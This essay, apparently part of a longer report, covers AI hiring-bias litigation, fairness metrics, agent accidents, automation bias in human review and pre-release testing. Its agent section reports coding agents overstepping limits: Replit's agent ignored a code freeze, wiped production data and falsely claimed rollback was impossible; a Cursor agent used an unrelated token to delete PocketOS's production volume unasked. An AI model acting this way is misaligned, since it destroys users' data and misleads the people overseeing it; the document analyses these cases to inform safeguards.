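In June 2026 Lin let most of the newer claims proceed. One concerns "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

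Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject the wider class actions that the plaintiffs want. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people in the group. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

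Workday also says that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument deserves some caution because people join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down, so their accounts would probably look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including successful ones, and record their ages. The lack of age data may help Workday in court, but it also means that these records can't show that its software is unbiased.

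### Why "fair" has several meanings

Workday defends its tools by pointing to the information they use, while Mobley's claim is about their results. A system can meet one of these standards of fairness and fail the other. Even people who agree to judge a system by its results can choose measures that conflict.

Suppose a detector checks essays from two groups of 1,000 students. AI wrote 30% of the essays in group A and 10% of those in group B. In both groups, the detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones.

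| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 300 | 100 |
| AI-written essays caught | 240 | 80 |
| Honest essays | 700 | 900 |
| Honest essays flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Precision | 240/310 = 77% | 80/170 = 47% |

An honest student has the same 10% risk of a false accusation in either group. But a teacher who punishes every flagged student would be right 77% of the time in group A and wrong more than half the time in group B. The formula for precision explains why. With *b* again for the base rate, *c* for the share of true cases caught and *f* for the share of the rest wrongly flagged, it implies that the number of correct flags for each wrong one is:

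(*c* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

The detector contributes a factor of *c*/*f*, which is 8 in both groups. The other factor depends only on the base rate and is 3/7 in group A and 1/9 in group B. Multiplying the two factors gives about 3.4 correct flags for each wrong one in group A and 0.9 in group B.

So a system cannot have the same *c*, *f* and precision in two groups with different base rates, unless it never raises a false alarm or never catches a true case. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. They considered three conditions. A given score must mean the same probability in every group, people who turn out to be true cases must have the same average score in every group, and people who turn out not to be must also have the same average score in every group. All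 three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Equalising precision in the example would create a different unfairness. To reach 77% precision in group B while still catching 80% of the AI-written essays, the detector would have to flag only 2.6% of that group's honest essays. Honest students in group A would then be almost four times as likely as those in group B to be falsely accused.

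Developers can reduce errors for every group without contradicting the theorem, and it doesn't justify a gap between groups when their base rates are equal. It also doesn't apply to speech recognition, where each recording has a correct transcript and a system could in principle reach the same low error rate for everyone.

### Which measure for which decision?

A dispute over COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, made this conflict famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be largely right about the figures because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among the black defendants.

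ProPublica's measure suits decisions that punish people, because it describes the risk to someone who has done nothing wrong. Northpointe's measure suits an official who has to interpret a score, because a score that means different things for different groups will mislead anyone who doesn't know that it does. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016 that when a decision offers a benefit, such as a loan or an interview, qualified people in every group should have the same chance of getting it.

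Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in 2018 against imposing any of these equalities as a rule. They proposed estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. Equalizing error rates can require different thresholds for different groups, so two people with the same risk are treated differently. Their argument is strong when the outcome is well measured but much weaker when the labels are biased. If annotators mark harmless tweets in one dialect as offensive, a classifier trained on those labels can repeat the mistake even with a single threshold.

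People who distrust the labels often compare selection rates instead, because that requires no judgement about who was qualified. American federal guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. If the flags in the example were invitations to interview, the rates would be 31% and 17%. The second is 55% of the first, so the tool would fail this test even though it identified suitable candidates equally well in both groups. Whether that is a fault depends on why the base rates differ, and especially on whether the employer's definition of "suitable" is sound.

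An American employer can't correct the difference by setting a separate threshold for each group, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. The employer can instead look for a better definition of the job's requirements, or remove a criterion that screens people out without predicting how well they would do the work.

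## What goes wrong when a language model can act on live systems?

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or changing records. Its mistakes can do damage before anyone sees them, whereas a chatbot's false answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. In the best-documented accidents of 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live databases during routine work. Each time, ordinary engineering faults let one bad command destroy far more than it should have.

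### How an agent works, and how its errors add up

The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a command, such as one to open a file or delete a table. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. The damage a command can do depends on the agent's permissions. These often come from a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of authority, whether a person or a program sends it.

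Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that a small error rate per step can make an agent that is reliable on short tasks fail nearly every long one.

Catching errors changes this figure a lot. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a check finds and repairs a share *d* of the errors, the chance of getting through *n* steps is:

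(1 − *e* × (1 − *d*))ⁿ

Repairing half of the errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million steps by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors as it went. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which every move has a definite right answer, which is true of few office tasks.

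Real errors also come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on standard test tasks, most of them with a human-checked label on every step. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. At those rates, an agent would complete 28 steps, the average length of a run, without a mistake about 43% of the time. If the same number of errors fell independently, it would do so about 25% of the time. The simple formula therefore underestimates both how often a run has no mistakes and how likely one mistake is to be followed by another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that part of the clustering may just reflect hard tasks, on which an agent makes many mistakes anyway.

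Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on the feedback it gets from the software around it. In Rahman's software engineering runs, the agents failed to catch 76% of first mistakes through their own reasoning, but still solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time.

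Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge agents' work. Using it to pick the best of several finished runs raised success on a terminal benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%. This works in a test environment, where every attempt starts from the same fresh copy, but on a live database the first attempt has already changed the data before the second begins.

An agent can also pass its test and still do harm. The same team found 65 unsafe actions. None was needed for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent filled its disk and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

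### Replit, July 2025: a freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to stop changing things, which he called a code freeze, and by his count had repeated the instruction 11 times in capital letters. But the agent could still write to the database, and Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

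After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, SaaStr reports. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025). The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible.

That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covers database changes. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. The false advice looks like an ordinary hallucination, but Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. Most details of the case come from Lemkin, but Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data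 and called this unacceptable.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026: the wrong list of things to delete

The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) classes seven of them as failures of agents or automated workflows. Two of the seven have detailed accounts from the people who lost data.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his blog alexeyondata, he describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources according to a "state file" listing what already exists. Claude had advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev rejected this advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

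Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file, which lists existing infrastructure, on the old one, so Terraform began creating everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied over an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one, and then proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to finish. The old file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, including the database and its automatic snapshots.

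When asked where the database was, the agent answered that it had been deleted. Grigorev could see no backup, but Amazon's support staff found a snapshot hidden from him and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows of course answers. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands at all.

### PocketOS, April 2026: a token in an unrelated file

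PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of its systems meant for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the production database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the whole thing took nine seconds.

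The deletion also removed the backups, so Crane had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens could be limited to one project or even one environment, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious to people creating a token. Both claims can be true, since a token limited to one project can still allow every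 operation within it.

### How much of this was the model's fault?

All three agents made errors. The PocketOS agent's was probably the worst, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it had to search for a way to do it. It is easier to imagine a person making the DataTalks.Club error. Grigorev read the agent's reason for using "terraform destroy", found it logical and let it continue, because he too believed that the list contained only duplicates.

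But none of these errors would have destroyed live data without a fault that existed before the agent started, and a careless script could have done the same damage. Replit had no separate test database, Grigorev had not switched on deletion protection, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer had asked for help after losing a volume. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, as the documentation stated (Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

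An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, and a record of the commands it sent is much more useful. A model asked why it deleted a database has no log of its reasons to consult, so it writes a plausible answer based on the conversation. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", which describes how a person might have behaved. Crane presents his agent's reply as a confession that it broke its safety rules, but the rule the agent quoted was about commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes.

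Companies also have an interest in who or what gets blamed. The Financial Times reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon calls the outage "user error", according to Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. An engineer may well have given Kiro too much access, but Kiro could still have used that access badly.

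### Failures between components

Many deployed systems join a language model to a document search, several outside tools and a program that coordinates them. Each part can work as designed while the whole produces nonsense. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in such systems:

| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 38 |
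| Text generation | 31 |
| Tools | 29 |
| Coordination between parts | 28 |
| Data formats and other connections | 24 |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new model for turning text into numbers, but the software kept converting users' questions with the old one. The two sets of numbers no longer matched, so the search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Paul and Nandy class 51% of the incidents as silent in this way. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

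The list of failure types is useful, but the percentages are weak evidence about AI systems in general. Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two AI components and only incidents with a documented cause, so the study can't show whether joints between components fail more often than models. They took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly from two popular toolkits, where developers tend to report software bugs. The other 53 came from a few unnamed organisations. Silent failures that nobody noticed are missing, so their true share could be higher than 51%.

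At least one of the incident descriptions is also doubtful. Paul and Nandy write that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs and then failed a test for equality, but those are the same number in the standard format that both programming languages use.

### Which safeguards work?

The most dependable safeguards work even when the model makes a mistake. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. If Crane's token had only been able to change web addresses, Railway would have refused the delete command whatever the agent had guessed. Separate test and live environments offer similar protection, provided that their credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could access a token that worked in production. Both measures work because a command without permission fails, though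 nobody appears to have measured how many accidents they prevent.

All three victims got their data back, which is direct evidence for making actions reversible. Two of them did so only because a hosting company held copies that they couldn't see, which was luck more than planning. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores one every night to check that it works. Replit separated its test and live databases, and by October 2025 it kept deleted databases for seven days (Palmer, 2025). Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour undo to deletions by programs. That window is long enough to recover a vanished database, which somebody notices within the hour, but it may be too short when an agent quietly deletes the wrong rows, if such mistakes take as long to find as Paul and Nandy's silent failures.

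Confirmation before risky actions has the best measured support. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. They counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the scope of the request. OpenHands asks before continuing, and the researchers ran the other three with their permission checks off:

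| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

The same model overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, and OpenHands's caution didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the products differ in more than whether they ask before acting, and the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. A person also rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic rules were acceptable. These all came from one type of scenario, which was common among the flagged runs of the other three products.

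Telling an agent its limits can help, but less reliably. When Claude Code ran with GLM-4.6 on 76 paired tasks, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had authorised raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1%. In the larger and more varied set of tasks, the same change made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters were of this kind. So were the stop commands that Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reportedly sent in February 2026 to an agent that was deleting her emails. Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) includes her case.

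Confirmation requests only help if the person knows what they are approving, and some programmers turn them off to save time. Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the deletion, but the command "terraform destroy" didn't show him which resources it would remove. He would have had a much better chance of stopping it if the request had named the course database.

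## Do people who check an AI system's output catch its errors?

Companies and public bodies often have a person check an imperfect model's output before anyone acts on it, assuming that this person will catch most of the mistakes. Uber's safety operator, Waymo's remote worker, the detectives who accepted a face match and the lawyers who filed invented citations all failed to catch one. But those cases became known because the check failed, so they don't show how often people catch errors. Experiments are a better guide, because researchers know which outputs are wrong.

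A reviewer can also make things worse by overruling a correct output. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs, but replaces a share *r* of the right ones with a wrong answer. After review:

share still wrong = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of a model's errors but also changes 5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer cuts the error rate to 8%. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 5.3%.

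To catch errors without adding new ones, a reviewer needs information that didn't come from the model, time to study it, the skill to judge it and the authority to overrule the model. The model's errors also have to be frequent enough to keep the reviewer alert. In a hypothetical screening programme where six women in every 1,000 have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would come across only about three missed cancers.

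### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

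| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to a working hospital.

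In a pilot study published in July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 mammography cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The share of AI-missed cancers that the typical reader caught fell from 71% to 39% when readers used the AI. If software misses 10% of cancers and readers never reject a correct mark, that drop would raise the share of cancers missed by both the software and the reader from 2.9% to 6.1%.

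Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on points in those images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That drop looks too small to explain the result. The readers probably looked at many of the cancers and found them less worrying because the software hadn't marked them.

False alarms did less harm. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that readers can examine a mark and reject it, but nothing prompts them to look again when the AI leaves no mark. Readers may also have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would produce both results. The test included only 14 cancers that the AI missed, too few to tell which explanation is right.

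Less experienced readers may be more swayed by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers gave a clean rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers gave a clean rating in 19 of 30 readings in both cases.

### Doctors with a flawed chatbot

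Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference material or both. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

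The doctors with unaltered chatbot advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Every doctor had access to the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

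Doctors also reject correct advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' trust in AI outputs with whether the outputs were correct. For a model that reasoned without outside tools, the published percentages imply that the doctors trusted 67 of 100 wrong outputs and distrusted 37 of 215 correct ones. They misjudged 104 outputs in total, four more than if they had trusted every output. They did significantly better with a model that used tools and let them follow its work.

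Explanations of an AI system's output don't always protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's output didn't eliminate this drop.

### People who followed a biased hiring tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a hiring tool's racial bias. They recruited 575 people in the United States online to shortlist men for 16 kinds of job, and 528 of them provided usable data. Each participant had four minutes to choose three candidates out of five. Two of the five were white, two were Asian, black or Hispanic, and all four of these were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Because people had to choose three, a sensible shortlist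 always favoured one group by two to one. The results for well-paid jobs were:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
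| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates. Some participants first took a test of unconscious racial associations, like those companies use in bias training. Taking the test appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

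People in the study had little reason to disagree with the AI, because any three of the four qualified candidates made a reasonable shortlist. They could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without harming the employer. A real recruiter with more time and something at stake might resist more, but recruiters often face near-ties too. A single shortlist of two white men and one black man is defensible, so this kind of bias becomes visible only when someone adds up hundreds of shortlists, which a person approving them one at a time does not do.

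### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

A reviewer who rarely works without an AI system may gradually lose the ability to correct it, an effect called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study covered only examinations done without the software, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

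This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

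A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
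|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the software's removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Budzyń and colleagues describe their result as a hypothesis for trials to test. For now, the evidence for automation bias, which occurs while the software is running, is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill.

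### Members of the public asking for medical advice

People without medical training have the added difficulty of giving the model the facts. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and were asked to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

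| | Relevant condition identified | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Someone with gallstones, for example, might report a stomach ache without mentioning where it hurts or that it follows meals. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers, which are hard for a person without medical knowledge to notice.

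These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap of about 60 points in identifying conditions is a strong reason not to judge a medical chatbot by its score on complete, well-written cases.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Sometimes a reviewer catches the error and it still causes harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's gun detector, which searches images from about 7,000 of the school district's cameras, flagged him. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's staff checked the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the district.

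The district's reviewers reached the opposite conclusion. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department official had cancelled it. But the system also sends alerts to school administrators for information. The principal, Kate Smith, didn't know about the cancellation, and at 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the Doritos bag.

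Omnilert blamed the mistake on the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who says the police showed him the image, said it "looked like a bag of chips." The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The district first said Smith had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are supposed to deal directly with the central security staff.

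The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, blames overreliance on AI. Omnilert's staff may have relied on the system too much, but the district's reviewers rejected its alert within two minutes. Their decision didn't stop the alert from reaching the police by a second route. The district responded with training and reminders. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, which closes that route. Its security director told The Baltimore Banner that Charles County had had no false positives.

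### Where people do better with AI

Large breast screening studies give the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives, and reduced radiologists' workload by 44%.

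Some of the extra cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Chance could easily produce this difference, which is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. AusDoc's headline claims more than that, but the result is still impressive for so much less work.

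In Germany, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly fewer women back (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The study covered 463,094 women, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so its results are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial's.

These results are compatible with automation bias. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 75 of 100 cancers. The AI marks 90 of them, and with its help the radiologist finds 81 of those 90 but only four of the ten it missed. The total rises to 85, even though the radiologist might have found seven of those ten without the AI.

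Neither study tested the AI alone, so they show that radiologists do better with AI but not whether adding a radiologist improves on the AI's own performance. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. In 477 of them (9.1%), they replaced a wrong unaided diagnosis with a right one. Of the assisted diagnoses, 91.3% were right, but the AI's own predictions were right 97.7% of the time. The pathologists must therefore have given a wrong diagnosis at least about 340 times when the AI had shown them the right one. A model that does this well in a trial may still do much worse at another hospital, which is a reason to keep having pathologists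 check its output.

### What makes review effective

The most direct way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to record it before showing them the AI's. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes adding a commercial AI to a screening programme after two radiologists had already read each mammogram. Cases the AI flagged went to a further human review. The AI could therefore add cancers to those the radiologists had found, but its failure to flag a case couldn't lead them to dismiss a cancer they had already found. However, this arrangement saves no reading time.

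When a reviewer has to see the AI's answer first, a warning about the particular case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models can easily spot planted errors but may share the errors ChatGPT makes by itself.

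A reviewer's decision also has to take effect everywhere the system's output is used. In Baltimore County, that would have meant withholding the alert from anyone who could call the police until the safety team had ruled on it. In hiring, the reviewer needs the power to stop using a tool when its overall results show a bias, as well as the power to change a single shortlist.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off to preserve their skill, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. An organisation can also mix known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work, as the experimenters did, to estimate how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. If the wrong changes outnumber the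 errors caught, the organisation would do better to send reviewers only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

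## How can a system be tested before release?

Because reviewers miss so many errors, a buyer needs to find most of a system's faults before anyone relies on it. Suppose a general practice wants software that decides from a nurse's photograph of a mole whether the patient should see a dermatologist. The practice should start with tests on stored photographs, which are cheap and put no patient at risk, and let the software affect care only in the final stage of testing.

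Before testing anything, the practice should write down what the software is for and what harm each kind of mistake could do. After a false negative, a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread, is sent home. A false positive leads to a specialist appointment, some worry and perhaps a scar from an unnecessary biopsy. The practice should also decide how to count photographs that the software rejects, since rejected photographs caused much of the trouble in the Thai clinics that used Google's software. It should set a pass mark before testing too, because people who have already paid for software find it easy to call a disappointing result good enough.

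### Has the model already seen the answers?

Leakage is a link between the inputs and the answers that exists only because of how the data was collected, selected or processed. It raises the test score but is absent when the system is in use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 reviews, spanning 17 scientific fields, that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. When they corrected the leakage in studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler, decades-old method.

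In skin image datasets, leakage often comes from having several photographs of the same mole. If developers divide the photographs at random, one may go into the training set and another into the test set, and the model can score well by recognising the mole. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports this fault in a public benchmark, where the overlap between training and test sets involved 886 images of 641 lesions. Developers can prevent this by dividing the data by patient before doing anything else with it.

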